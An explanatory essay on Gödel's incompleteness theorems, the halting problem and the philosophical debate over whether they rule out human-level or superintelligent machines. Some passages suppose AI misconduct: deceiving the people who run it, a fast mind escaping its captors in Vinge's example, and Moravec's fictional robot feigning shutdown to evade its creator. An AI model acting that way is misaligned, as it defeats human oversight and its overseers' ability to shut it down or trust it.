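# Gödel, the halting problem and the early debates over machine superintelligence

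## The theorems and the first arguments drawn from them

In his incompleteness theorems of 1931, the Austrian logician Kurt Gödel showed that no one set of axioms and rules settles every question of arithmetic. In 1936 the English mathematician Alan Turing showed that no computer program can solve the halting problem, which is to tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Both proofs hold for any machine that follows rules, however fast or large, so people began to draw conclusions from them about artificial minds almost as soon as electronic computers existed.

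From the 1990s to the 2010s, the same theorems came up in a narrower dispute about superintelligence, meaning a machine far more capable than people at almost all intellectual work. Philosophers, physicists, computer scientists and members of a few internet mailing lists argued over whether such a machine was possible and whether anyone could make it safe. The physicist Roger Penrose and others held that the theorems show no program can match human mathematical thought. Other writers concluded that nobody could ever prove an advanced AI safe, and some researchers treated the theorems as an engineering problem for programs that reason about themselves. How well these readings hold up depends on exactly what the theorems rule out, which is usually less than one-line summaries suggest.

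### Programs and decidable questions

A program is a finite list of instructions that a machine can follow without judgement. Turing made this exact with an imaginary device, now called a Turing machine. Its head reads one symbol at a time from a paper tape, then follows a finite table to rewrite the symbol and move one square left or right. The table does the job of a modern computer program, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Turing* explains. The tape never runs out and the machine has unlimited time, so faster hardware cannot get around a limit that applies to Turing machines.

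Some Turing machines are universal, meaning they can read the table of any other machine as data and do what that machine would have done. A program is thus also a string of symbols, and every proof below depends on a program's ability to take another program, or its own text, as input.

The Church–Turing thesis, named after Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church, is the claim that no step-by-step method can do more than Turing's definition allows. It has no proof, because "method" had no exact meaning before Turing and Church supplied one. Turing argued for it from what a human clerk can do with pencil, paper and written rules. Church's definition looks nothing like Turing's but covers exactly the same functions. In lecture notes from 2006, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson found no serious challenge to the thesis in the previous seventy years. He also noted that if the thesis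 is a claim about physical reality, it covers the human brain too.

A yes-or-no question is decidable if a single program answers it correctly in every case, and undecidable if no program does. "Is this number prime?" has infinitely many cases, and a short program answers them all by trying every smaller divisor. Only a question with infinitely many cases can be undecidable. Whether one particular program stops is a question with a single case, so it is decidable. Either a program that prints "yes" or a program that prints "no" answers it correctly, even if nobody knows which.

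### The halting problem

The halting problem is the question of whether a given program, run on a given input, ever stops. Running the program answers the question only if it stops, because a program still running after a year might stop the next day or never.

Turing's proof that the halting problem is undecidable needs only the special case in which a program receives its own text as input. The version here follows Oberhoff's *Incompleteness Ex Machina* (2019).

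1. Suppose that some program H solves the problem. H takes the text of any program A and always finishes. It prints "stops" if A stops when run on its own text, and "runs forever" if A does not.
2. Use H to build another program, D. When D receives the text of a program A, it first runs H on that text.
3. If H prints "runs forever", D stops. If H prints "stops", D goes into an endless loop.
4. Now run D on its own text.
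5. If D stops, then H must have printed "runs forever" about D, and H was wrong.
6. If D does not stop, then H must have printed "stops" about D, and H was wrong again.
7. H therefore gives a wrong answer about D whatever D does. The argument works for any H, so no program solves the halting problem.

For each proposed solver, the proof constructs a program on which that solver fails. Another solver may handle that program correctly and fail on a different one. The proof does not identify any program whose behaviour is unknowable, and in practice many individual cases are easy. For example, a programmer can prove that a program halts if it only prints a word and ends, or if all its loops repeat a number of times fixed in advance.

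The halting problem can also be easy for whole families of programs. The busy beaver number BB(n) is the largest number of steps that a Turing machine with n internal states can take, starting from a blank tape, before it stops. Aaronson lists BB(4) as 107, so if a four-state machine started on a blank tape is still running after 107 steps, it will never stop. But no program can compute BB(n) for every n, because such a program would solve the halting problem.

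A program that checks whether other programs stop can also avoid ever being wrong if it may answer "don't know" as well as "stops" or "runs forever". Turing's theorem allows such a program, and allows improved versions that say "don't know" less often, but it rules out one that is always right and never says "don't know". Much of the later argument about AI safety depends on whether "don't know" is an acceptable answer.

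### Rice's theorem

Many other questions about programs are undecidable because a method for answering them would also solve the halting problem. Computer scientists prove this by reduction. They show that anyone who could answer question B could use the answers to solve question A, so if A is undecidable, B must be undecidable too.

Printing the digit 1 at some point is a simple and harmless thing for a program to do. Suppose a program R can read the text of any program and correctly report whether that program ever prints 1.

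1. Choose any program P, together with its input, whose halting is in question.
2. Write a new program P′ with two instructions: run P with its printing switched off, then print 1.
3. If P stops, P′ gets to its second instruction and prints 1.
4. If P never stops, P′ never gets there and prints nothing.
5. So P′ prints 1 exactly when P stops, and R's report on P′ reveals whether P stops.

Nobody has to run P′. Writing it takes a moment, and R does the rest by inspecting the text. Since the trick works for every P, R would solve the halting problem, and so R cannot exist. (The printing of P has to go off in step 2 because P might print a 1 of its own before looping forever.)

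In 1953 the American mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published the general result that no program can decide, for all programs, any non-trivial property of what they compute. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and some lack it. The proof is nearly the same as in the example. We can assume that a program which only loops forever lacks the property, because if it has it, we can work with the opposite property instead. Some program Q has the property. To find out whether P stops, we would write a new program that runs P silently and then does whatever Q does, and check whether it has the property. If P stops, the new program computes what Q computes and has the property. Otherwise it loops forever and lacks it.

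Rice's theorem applies only to questions about what a program computes, so it does not cover questions about the program's text, such as whether it is longer than a hundred lines. It also does not cover questions with a time limit, such as whether a program prints 1 within its first thousand steps, because running the program for a thousand steps gives the answer. Like Turing's theorem, it rules out only a single method that works for every program. A programmer can still prove that a program consisting of the single instruction "print 0" never prints 1. If "prints 1" is replaced with "harms someone", the same two-line construction gives the later argument that no general test for safe AI can exist, and the same conditions apply to that argument.

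### Formal systems and the incompleteness theorems

Gödel's theorems are about proof, so they need an exact definition of proof. A formal system consists of axioms and rules of proof that a machine can check. In *Human and Machine Logic* (1967), I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing during the war, defined one as a finite alphabet, some strings of its symbols that serve as axioms, and a finite set of rules that turn strings already proved into new ones. A proof is then a finite sequence of statements, each of which is an axiom or, as *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem for Computer Users* puts it, follows from previous statements by a rule. The standard example of a formal system is Peano arithmetic, whose axioms cover addition, multiplication and reasoning by induction.

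Because checking a proof is mechanical, a program can go through all possible strings in order of length, test whether each is a valid proof, and print the conclusion of each one that is. It will eventually print every theorem of the system. For present purposes, a formal system can therefore be treated as a program that prints theorems, which links Gödel's subject to Turing's.

The arguments often refer to three properties of formal systems. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. It is complete if, for every statement in its language, it proves either the statement or its negation. It is sound if it proves only true statements. A sound system is consistent, since a statement and its negation cannot both be true, but a consistent system may still be unsound. Oberhoff gives the example of a government that denies a fire at one of its nuclear reactors.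 Until somebody confesses, the denials can be consistent with each other even though they are false.

The first incompleteness theorem, in its modern form, is that every consistent formal system with enough arithmetic leaves some statements undecided, proving neither them nor their negations. The second is that no such system can prove its own consistency. (Logicians also call a statement "undecidable" when a particular system leaves it open. That is a relation between one statement and one system, and it has to be kept apart from the undecidability of a question with infinitely many cases.)

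Gödel proved the first theorem by constructing, for a system F, an arithmetical sentence G that amounts to "F does not prove G". If F proves G, it can also verify that proof and so prove that G is provable. This contradicts G, so F is inconsistent. If F is consistent but proves the negation of G, it proves that a proof of G exists when there is none. F is then unsound but not necessarily inconsistent, so Gödel had to assume slightly more than consistency to rule this out. In 1936 the American logician J. Barkley Rosser removed the need for the extra assumption by using a sentence that amounts to "for every proof of this sentence there is a shorter disproof".

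For a sound system the halting problem gives a much shorter proof.

1. Suppose that F is sound and complete, and can express statements about whether programs stop.
2. To find out whether a program A stops, search through all strings in order until one of them is a proof in F of "A stops" or of "A never stops".
3. Since F is complete, one of these proofs exists and the search will end.
4. Since F is sound, the statement it proves is true.
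5. The search is a program that solves the halting problem. No such program exists, so F is not complete.

If A stops after a thousand steps, writing out those steps proves that it stops. The unprovable truths in this argument must therefore have the form "A never stops". *Turing Machines and Understanding Computational Complexity* (2012) presents the first theorem this way, stating that every sound system that extends Peano arithmetic fails to prove some true statement of non-halting.

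Oberhoff gives a specific example of a true statement that the formal system F cannot prove. The example uses a program that searches for a proof in F that the program itself never stops, and that stops if it finds one. If F proved that the program never stops, the program would find the proof and stop, so F would have proved something false. If F is sound, it therefore contains no such proof, and the program runs forever without F being able to prove that it does. People who accept that F is sound can follow this reasoning and conclude that the statement is true. Lucas and Penrose built their case on this apparent advantage of the person over the system.

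Kirst and Peters (2023) note that the usual version of the short proof relies on soundness and does not readily supply a concrete unprovable sentence, which leaves it weaker even than Gödel's original theorem. Aaronson recovered the full strength in a blog post, *Rosser's Theorem via Turing machines*, by starting from a different undecidable problem: reporting whether a machine ends by accepting or by rejecting, with either answer allowed if the machine runs forever. No program can do this and always finish, but a complete and consistent system would make it possible, even if the system were unsound.

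Even a very strong system cannot settle whether certain individual machines halt. *Curious properties of free hypergraph C\*-algebras* (2018) gives a proof of this for ZFC, the set theory in which mathematicians can do almost all of their ordinary work. This does not make the halting of that one machine undecidable in Turing's sense, and a stronger system may settle it. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, describes a pattern in which Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency but second-order arithmetic can, second-order arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency but third-order arithmetic can, and so on.

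### Löb's theorem

The second incompleteness theorem follows from a result that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. By Löb's theorem, a suitable formal system F can prove "if F proves P, then P is true" only for statements P that it already proves. One might expect F to prove this for every P, since it is only a modest assertion of F's own reliability.

In the proof, □P is short for "F proves P". Three facts about a system with enough arithmetic do most of the work:

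- (a) If F proves A, then F proves □A, because a proof is a finite object that F can check.
- (b) F proves that if □(if A, then B) and □A, then □B, because two proofs can go end to end to make a third.
- (c) F proves that if □A, then □□A. This is fact (a) again, now proved inside F.

The remaining ingredient is Gödel's method of self-reference, which yields a sentence S that F proves equivalent to "if □S, then P". It resembles the old puzzle sentence "if this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists". Assume, as the theorem requires, that F proves "if □P, then P". Then:

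1. F proves that S implies "if □S, then P". That is half of the equivalence.
2. By (a) and (b), F proves that if □S, then □(if □S, then P). Applying (b) once more, F proves that if □S and □□S, then □P.
3. By (c), □S already gives □□S. So F proves that if □S, then □P.
4. By the assumption, □P gives P. So F proves that if □S, then P.
5. But that is the very statement to which S is equivalent, so F proves S.
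6. By (a), F proves □S. Together with step 4, F proves P.

To get the second incompleteness theorem, let P be a contradiction such as 0 = 1. Since F can refute 0 = 1, the statement "if F proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" is equivalent in F to "F does not prove 0 = 1", which expresses the consistency of F. If F proves this statement, then by Löb's theorem F also proves 0 = 1 and is inconsistent. So a consistent F cannot prove its own consistency.

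The American logician George Boolos explained Gödel's second incompleteness theorem using only words of one syllable, in a passage that *Hilbert's tenth problem, Gödel's incompleteness, Halting problem, a unifying perspective* (2018) reproduces. His example was the claim that nobody can prove that two plus two is five. If mathematics contained a proof of that claim, it would also contain a proof that two plus two is five.

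It follows that a system that proves its own consistency is inconsistent, so such a proof is no reassurance. The theorem also gives an example of a system that is consistent but unsound. If F is consistent, adding the axiom "F is inconsistent" creates no contradiction, because F cannot refute it, yet the axiom is false. Aaronson calls the resulting system a "self-hating theory".

A consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, but people can still have good reasons to think it consistent. They can prove its consistency in a stronger system, or rely on long experience with the axioms.

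### Arguments from the theorems before 1990

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) discussed a "mathematical objection" to thinking machines based on these results. For any digital computer that answers questions, there is a question about a closely related machine that it will answer wrongly or not at all. Objectors claim that the human intellect has no such limitation, but Turing replied that nobody had proved this. He wrote that people often answer wrongly too, and that outwitting one machine does not mean outwitting all machines at once, since another may be cleverer.

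Gödel drew a more guarded conclusion in 1951. His argument concerns an ideal mathematician who has unlimited time and memory and proves only truths. If one formal system yields exactly the same theorems as this mathematician, then by the first incompleteness theorem there is some truth of arithmetic that neither can prove. Hence either the human mind surpasses every finite machine, or some arithmetical problems are absolutely unsolvable, meaning that no proof a human mind can conceive will settle them. Gödel believed that the mind surpasses every machine, but according to Koellner, he thought he had established only that at least one of these holds.

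The Oxford philosopher John Lucas dropped the second alternative. In *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, Lucas (1961) argued that every machine corresponds to a formal system, that every consistent system with arithmetic has a Gödel sentence it cannot prove, and that a person can see that the sentence is true. He concluded that no machine is an adequate model of the mind. He replied to Turing that nobody has to beat all machines at once, because anyone who thinks the mind is a machine must say which one, and that machine will be unable to prove its own Gödel sentence. The argument's weak point is that the Gödel sentence is sure to be true only if the system is consistent. Lucas conceded that there is no absolute proof of consistency, but argued that people must assume their own consistency to think at all.

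Good held the two views that later disputants tended to set against each other. In 1965 he predicted an "intelligence explosion": a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design still better machines, leaving human intelligence far behind. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky later opened his own analysis of the idea with the paragraph containing this prediction. In 1967, in *Human and Machine Logic*, Good rejected Lucas's argument on the grounds that constructing a Gödel sentence is a routine procedure, which a second computer could do as well as Lucas could. Lucas had anticipated this objection: a machine with the procedure built in is a new machine, with a new Gödel sentence that a person can still see to be true. Good granted that the series never ends and that the contest becomes one of counting past infinity, through the transfinite ordinals, but he saw no reason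 why a person should count further than a well-written program. He argued that if Lucas could describe how to improve on any given program, someone could program the improvement, and that if Lucas could not describe it, his argument failed.

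## The case that Gödel's theorem rules out human-level machines

The Gödelian argument reached a wide public in 1989, when the Oxford mathematician and physicist Roger Penrose published *The Emperor's New Mind*, in which he argued that no computer can reproduce human consciousness. In a passage singled out by the neurophysiologist Eccles, Penrose describes the ability to "divine" truth from falsity as the hallmark of consciousness. His main evidence that people have this ability and computers do not was mathematics. The book was heavily criticized, and according to Times Higher Education's *The ascendancy of man*, Penrose wrote its successor, *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), to clear up misunderstandings.

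Gödel's theorem had changed Penrose's own mind decades earlier. In a reply to critics in the journal *Psyche*, Penrose (1996) recalled that before 1952 his views were close to "strong AI", the view that having a mind is just running the right program. It troubled him that some mathematical truths might lie beyond human reason. Then, as a graduate student at Cambridge, he sat in on a logic course and learned what Gödel had proved. He took the theorem to show how people can go beyond any fixed set of rules, provided they can trust the rules. Since any such set of rules amounts to a computation, he concluded that human understanding must be more than computation.

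### Penrose's argument from soundness

Lucas had applied Gödel's theorem to one person's mind, whereas Penrose applies it to the methods of proof that mathematicians share. Penrose asks what those methods could prove in principle, given enough time and care.

He needs only one kind of mathematical claim, that a particular computation runs forever. A system's Gödel sentence can take this form, as the claim that a program searching the system's proofs for a contradiction will never find one. For this argument, a system counts as sound if it never proves that a computation runs forever when it actually stops.

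1. Suppose that a formal system F captures every method by which mathematicians can reach certain truth about such claims.
2. Mathematicians can see that F is sound. Its axioms and rules are the ones they rely on, and they would not rely on a rule that they thought could lead from truth to falsehood.
3. A sound system is consistent, and the Gödel sentence of a consistent system is true. Mathematicians can follow this reasoning, so they can see that the Gödel sentence of F is true.
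4. By Gödel's theorem, F cannot prove its Gödel sentence.
5. Mathematicians can therefore establish something that F cannot, so F did not capture all their methods after all.
6. The reasoning works for any F, so no formal system captures their methods, and neither does any program.

Most of the difficulty lies in the claim that mathematicians can see that F is sound. In *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* (1995), the philosopher David Chalmers explains that Chapter 2 of *Shadows* concludes only that mathematicians do not use a procedure that they can know to be sound. Chalmers believes that AI is possible, but he accepts this conclusion. He says Chapter 3 is meant to show that mathematicians also do not use a sound procedure whose soundness they cannot know.

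Penrose sees three ways to resist the argument. Human mathematics might be fundamentally unsound. Mathematicians might follow an algorithm that nobody can know. Or they could know the algorithm but be unable to tell that it is the one they follow. He grants that all three are logically possible but finds none plausible.

He answers the suggestion that mathematicians' reasoning is unsound by saying that they do make mistakes but can correct them, given time. The argument concerns the standard they use to recognise a mistake, and what they could establish if they met it. He adds that nearly all detailed science depends on mathematics, so a scientist who rejects the soundness of mathematics must also give up much else.

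Penrose has two main replies to the idea of an unknowable algorithm. The first, already in *The Emperor's New Mind*, is that mathematicians do not defer to obscure rules. They accept a proof because they can break each step down into something simple and obvious, so their methods ought to be open to inspection. The second is that such an algorithm would be hard to explain by natural selection. People who trust standard set theory can also accept its Gödel sentence, which the theory cannot prove. An algorithm behind human mathematics would have to handle questions at least that subtle, yet no such question affected whether our remote ancestors survived. Penrose finds it much easier to believe that natural selection favoured a general capacity to understand, and that this capacity is not an algorithm.

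*Shadows* also considers the objection that a person makes only a finite number of statements in a lifetime, so a computer with a long enough table of stored answers could give all the same answers without non-computable powers. Penrose replies that whoever fills in the table with correct answers needs a way to judge which answers are correct, and that is the ability in dispute.

### The argument from "I am F"

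If F is as complicated as a brain, mathematicians would find it hard to look at F and see that it is sound. *Shadows* contains another argument that does not require them to. Chalmers considered it more novel and more interesting than the argument from soundness, and said that most commentators had missed it. Penrose agreed that it was the central new argument of the book, although the simpler argument had always been enough to convince him.

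In this argument, "I am F" means "F captures every method of proof open to me", and G(F) is the Gödel sentence of F.

1. I suppose that I am F. I do not have to know that this is so, or to have checked F.
2. I trust my own methods of proof to yield only truths. If I am F, then F is sound.
3. Let F′ be the system F with the statement "I am F" added as an axiom. Adding a true statement to a sound system gives another sound system. So if I am F, then F′ is sound.
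4. The Gödel sentence of a sound system is true. So if I am F, then G(F′) is true.
5. I have now established the statement "if I am F, then G(F′)". If F captures all my methods, F can establish that statement too.
6. F′ contains everything in F and also has the axiom "I am F". F′ can therefore prove G(F′).
7. By Gödel's theorem, a sound F′ cannot prove G(F′). The supposition has led to a contradiction, so I am not F.

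Chalmers points out that when the reasoner supposes "I am F", the larger system F′ ends up proving its own Gödel sentence. Proving only the Gödel sentence of the smaller system F would be unremarkable, since stronger systems often do this for weaker ones. The supposition guarantees that F′ is sound, and it is also the extra axiom that F′ needs to repeat the reasoning.

In Chalmers's version the reasoner knows that she is F, so the conclusion is weaker. People might be formal systems, but nobody could find out which one. Chalmers thought that even this would threaten AI, because no study of the brain could then reveal the program behind a person's reasoning. Penrose holds that the reasoner only needs to suppose that she is F. In his version, people cannot be any system that someone could in principle write down and show them, whether or not they come to believe it describes them.

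Reasoning about oneself in this way can look like the paradox of the sentence "this sentence is false". Penrose raised this worry himself in *Shadows*. He answered that the reasoner in his argument judges only whether computations stop. Paradoxes about truth, or about the set of all sets, arise when a system may make claims about anything, including all of its own claims. He sees nothing contradictory in a reasoner that trusts its own methods when its subject matter is restricted. The argument needs that trust, because without it the reasoner could not infer "F is sound" from "I am F".

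### The robot mathematician

*Shadows* also presents this reasoning as a dialogue, set in the future, between Albert Imperator and a robot he has built, the Mathematically Justified Cybersystem. Penrose describes the robot as slightly better than people at mathematical understanding and far better at calculation. It belongs to a society of robots called SMIRC, which certifies mathematical proofs. In Moravec's summary (*Roger Penrose's Gravitonic Brains*, 1995), the robot insists that SMIRC never makes mistakes.

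The robot's present program may be far too large and tangled for anyone to read, so Albert relies on the procedures he used to build it. These can include neural networks, random inputs, simulated surroundings and even a form of natural selection among robots. Albert knows what he did, and the robot can easily understand it in detail. From these procedures one could in principle construct a formal system that yields every claim SMIRC would ever certify.

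Albert asks the robot to consider the Gödel sentence of that system. If SMIRC never makes mistakes, the sentence is true and SMIRC cannot certify it. But the robot has just reasoned from "Albert built us in this way" to the truth of the sentence, and SMIRC is supposed to certify whatever its members can see to be true. The robot therefore cannot believe both that it came from Albert's procedures and that SMIRC is infallible. It keeps its faith in SMIRC, decides that God must have implanted a divine algorithm in the robots through the chance elements in their construction, and announces that it is God's messenger. Albert shuts it down with a secret control.

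Penrose does not believe a computer could ever hold such a conversation. He grants that ordinary AI methods can produce an intelligent mathematical robot only so that he can show that this assumption leads to an absurdity.

The robot ends by appealing to chance, but Penrose argues in the surrounding sections that random elements make no essential difference to what the robots can do. He also addresses the obvious suggestion that SMIRC sometimes makes mistakes. He argues that he needs to consider only a finite collection of the robots' claims, and that mistakes would let the robots escape his argument only if something prevented every computational method from removing the mistakes from that collection. He compares such an obstacle to a conspiracy. He left most of this out of the dialogue, partly for length and partly because the story called for an arrogant robot, which would not admit to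 serious error.

### Penrose's physics and Lucas's later defence

Penrose thinks the mind depends on the physical brain, so if people can do something no computation can do, some physical process must be impossible to simulate on a computer. He looks for this process in an unsolved problem of quantum theory. The theory allows an object to be in a combination of several states at once, but does not explain how one definite state emerges. Penrose proposes that such combinations are unstable because of the way gravity shapes space and time, and that a law no computer can calculate determines which state emerges. He and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff suggest that this happens in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside cells, where a single such event could adjust the connections between thousands of neurons, and they have defended the model together against its critics. Penrose concedes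 that nobody has found the new law and that his reasons for expecting it to be non-computable are far from conclusive.

*The Gödelian Argument* (Lucas, 2003), the text of a talk Lucas gave in Oxford in 1996, holds that science explains natural events by their regularities, while we explain what people do by their reasons. Lucas uses Gödel's theorem only to show that the first kind of explanation cannot replace the second, and he does not call for any new physics.

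Lucas's defence takes the form of a contest. A "Mechanist" produces a machine and says it is a model of a particular person's mind. That person, whom Lucas calls the Mentalist, asks whether the machine can prove its own Gödel sentence. If the Mechanist says yes, the machine is inconsistent. An inconsistent machine can prove anything, including that two and two make five, and Lucas argues that it cannot be a model of a mind, because minds are selective about what they assert. If the Mechanist says no, there is something the machine cannot prove, so it is consistent. Its Gödel sentence is then true, and the Mentalist knows this although the machine cannot prove it.

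This is a reply to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. When Lucas first put the argument to him in a bar in Princeton, Putnam asked how anyone could know that the system is consistent. In the contest, the Mechanist has to vouch for the machine's consistency, because otherwise the machine is not a serious candidate, so the Mentalist does not have to prove it. Lucas also cites the German logician Gerhard Gentzen, who proved Peano arithmetic consistent using principles that it does not contain.

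Another common objection is that no one person could understand a machine as complex as a brain. Lucas answers that the Mentalist may call on every mathematician in the world and on computers. He replies to Good's point about the transfinite ordinals by saying that no algorithm names them all. When the existing names run out, he says, people invent new ones by ingenuity rather than by rule, and he is confident that they always can.

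Winning the contest would show only that the person is not that machine. It would not make the person better overall, and Lucas does not claim that it would. He offers a method of refutation to adapt to each new case rather than a general proof.

### Bringsjord on the Singularity

Penrose and Lucas were arguing about machines that match people. Selmer Bringsjord, a logician and AI researcher at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in New York State, argued directly against superintelligence. He disputed the Singularity, a later name for the intelligence explosion that Good had predicted. Chalmers had defended its possibility in a 2010 article that became the subject of a symposium in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. The editor's *Introduction* (Awret 2012) outlines the case: there will be human-level AI; if so, there will soon be AI that exceeds human intelligence (AI+); and if so, there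 will soon be AI that exceeds it enormously (AI++). Chalmers meant that the whole process would happen "within centuries", and he allowed for catastrophes or a decision to stop.

Bringsjord's first line of attack was that the believers had no evidence. Bringsjord and Bringsjord (2011), in *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, found neither a rational argument nor empirical support for the belief, and concluded that its holders were fideists, people who believe on faith alone. His contribution to the symposium went further and called the belief "logically brittle". It uses a ranking of machines by what they can compute. Level M2 contains everything that a Turing machine can do, and level M3 contains machines that can do more, such as solve the halting problem. Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, his reply to the symposium, reports the main argument, which comes to this:

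1. AI runs on ordinary computers, so the first human-level AI will be at level M2.
2. A machine at level M2 cannot create a machine at level M3.
3. A series of machines that starts at M2, each designing the next, therefore never leaves M2.
4. AI++ would have to be at level M3.
5. The series therefore never reaches AI++, and one of the premises in the case for the Singularity is false.

The second premise is easy to justify when the new machine is itself a program. If an ordinary program could write another program that solves the halting problem, running one and then the other would be an ordinary computation that solves it, which Turing proved impossible. In Mind Matters' *What AI Machines Won't Be Able to Achieve* (2022), a podcast interview, Bringsjord called this an elementary fact that Turing knew well. He said that if machines could create others at a higher level, no theorem about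 the limits of a class of machines would mean anything.

The fourth premise equates a great increase in intelligence with a move to a higher level of computation. Machines that stay at M2 can still become faster, so Bringsjord has to explain why greater speed would not be enough. In the interview he argued that speed has little to do with intelligence. Nobody knows how long Aristotle took to invent logic, and nobody would think less of him if it took a month. Picasso worked fast and Rembrandt could take months over a painting, but that does not make Picasso the better painter.

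Chalmers reports a further argument, in which Bringsjord places people at level M3. If AI can never leave M2, it cannot reach even human level, and the case for the Singularity fails at its first step. Bringsjord bases the claim about people on Gödelian arguments he has made elsewhere. Someone who thinks Penrose and Lucas are wrong about people could still accept the main argument, which does not need this claim.

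The Czech computer scientist Jiří Wiedermann took a similar approach in *A computability argument against superintelligence* (2012). He models thinking systems as programs that keep changing as they interact with the world, which makes them more powerful than a classical Turing machine. He arranges these systems in an infinite hierarchy and defines superintelligence as any level above the human one. His argument is thus compatible with minds that exceed Turing's limits.

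### What would follow for AI risk

If these arguments are right, the intelligence explosion cannot happen as Good described it. On Penrose's view, a machine that runs a program could never surpass people at everything, because mathematics would always be an exception. On Bringsjord's view, programs could keep designing better programs, but the series would never reach the superintelligence Chalmers had in mind.

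People still use impossibility arguments to dismiss fears of AI. *Mind Mechanism and Materialism*, a 2025 essay on the website Against Professional Philosophy, restates Lucas and Penrose's reasoning as part of a case against artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) makes a different argument, that AGI is impossible because building it would require modelling systems that mathematics cannot adequately describe. It treats the idea of hyperintelligent machines that "switch off" mankind as an exaggeration.

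Even if no machine can match human understanding, it follows that no machine is a grave danger only if doing grave harm requires human understanding. Gödel's theorem does not support that assumption. The arguments of Penrose and Lucas are about what people can know for certain in mathematics. A machine does not need that kind of certainty to break into a computer network, design a weapon or deceive the people who run it, and it can make some mistakes and still succeed. Bringsjord himself says that a program can beat people at chess without matching human intelligence. The same may be true of activities in which losing to a machine would matter much more.

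The conclusions are also limited to machines that only compute. If brains use non-computable physics, as Penrose believes, engineers might one day build devices that use it too. Lucas said in his talk that he had never ruled out artificial minds and that people might eventually create "something of silicon with a mind of its own", though he would deny that its mind was a program.

Penrose has not changed his position as AI has improved. In a 2024 conversation, FQxI's *Are Quantum & Consciousness Connected?*, he again explained why he thinks consciousness goes beyond computable physics. According to a summary on the website TubeGraph, he told the interview channel mk_thisisit that "artificial intelligence" is the wrong name, because intelligence requires consciousness and computers will never have it. He prefers "artificial cleverness", and compares today's systems to mathematics students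 who are good at repeating what they have learned without understanding it. According to another TubeGraph summary, he calls these systems powerful but says they do not know what they are doing.

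## The case that superintelligence can come regardless of Gödel

People who expected superintelligence gave two answers to Lucas and Penrose. One was that any limit the theorems place on machines also applies to people, so the theorems give people no advantage. The other was that a machine can be far more capable than people and still have limits, just as a car can outrun any sprinter without approaching the speed of light. The answers are independent, so someone who believes that people surpass machines at mathematics can still accept that machines will surpass people at nearly everything else. Between 1993 and 2010, proponents of these answers argued carefully for some parts of them and assumed others.

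### Vinge and Moravec

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer at San Diego State University, brought the word "Singularity" into wide use with *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge 1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. He predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

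Vinge brings up Penrose when he asks whether the Singularity might never happen. He calls the arguments of Penrose and the philosopher John Searle "widely respected" and does not try to refute either. (Searle holds that a computer could give all the right answers by running a program and still understand nothing.) Vinge instead reports the views of participants at a workshop called "How We Will Build a Machine that Thinks", which the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines Corporation held in August 1992. They generally agreed that minds can exist on non-biological hardware and that algorithms are central to minds. Vinge concedes that the workshop's title hinted at their sympathies.

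Participants at the workshop disagreed about hardware. Some thought the largest computers of 1992 were within a factor of a thousand of the human brain. Most expected parity in ten to forty years, and a few suspected that single neurons compute so much that the brain was as much as ten billion times more powerful than those computers. Vinge wrote that if those few were right, or if Penrose's or Searle's critique was valid, the Singularity might never come. In that case, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work, and the world would have very powerful computers in which nothing ever "woke up". This prediction is a poor test of Penrose's argument, which does not imply that machines will fail at designing chips.

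Vinge's paper contains better material for an answer than the workshop does, although he did not use it as one. He thought that people might reach superhuman intelligence more easily by connecting themselves to computers and networks than by building a separate AI. A person with a computer keeps whatever non-computable ability Penrose thinks people have, so the Gödelian argument does not rule out this route. Vinge also described "weak superhumanity", a mind like a human one that runs much faster. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly, and argued that they would find a way out within some years of their own time. Such a mind would outdo people without proving anything that people could not prove in principle. But the example assumes a machine equivalent to a person, which Penrose says no program can be. Vinge also did not think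 speed was enough for everything. He doubted that a dog's mind would reach any human insight by running very fast for a thousand years.

Hans Moravec, the Carnegie Mellon roboticist whose hardware estimate most of the workshop had accepted, challenged Penrose in a 1995 review of *Shadows of the Mind*. He wrote it as a sequel to the dialogue in which Albert Imperator shuts down his deranged robot. In the sequel, the robot has only pretended to shut down, and Albert is Penrose in a mask. The robots keep Penrose young out of gratitude, and his birthday is their biggest holiday. They say he helped machine intelligence the way Bishop Wilberforce, the Victorian opponent of evolution, helped Darwin. In their account, people saw such a capable advocate of human superiority lose and concluded that the position itself was weak.

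The robot points out that it can assert the Gödel sentence of SMIRC, the robots' proof-certifying society, as well as Penrose can, by using its own proof-checking system, separate from SMIRC's. Penrose replies that the robot's own system must have a Gödel sentence too. The robot answers with a Gödel sentence for Penrose: "Penrose must err to believe this sentence." Suppose Penrose believes it. If the sentence is true, he errs, because that is what it means for it to be true. If it is false, he errs by believing something false. He errs either way, so the sentence is true. The robot can see that it is true, but Penrose cannot believe it without making a mistake.

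Penrose objects that this is only the liar paradox in loose English, whereas his own formula is precise. The robot replies that Penrose never wrote the formula out. He only named it and described how to derive it from SMIRC's program, which is too long for him to read in a lifetime. The robots, however, have scanned his hundred trillion synapses and keep a model of him, along with a Gödel sentence for it.

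The English sentence alone does not answer Penrose, because it concerns error in general, and he restricts his argument to claims about whether computations stop. Constructing a sentence about Penrose of that restricted kind requires a program that yields all his mathematical beliefs. Moravec gives the robots such a program, but Penrose denies that one can exist, so the review here assumes what it needs to prove.

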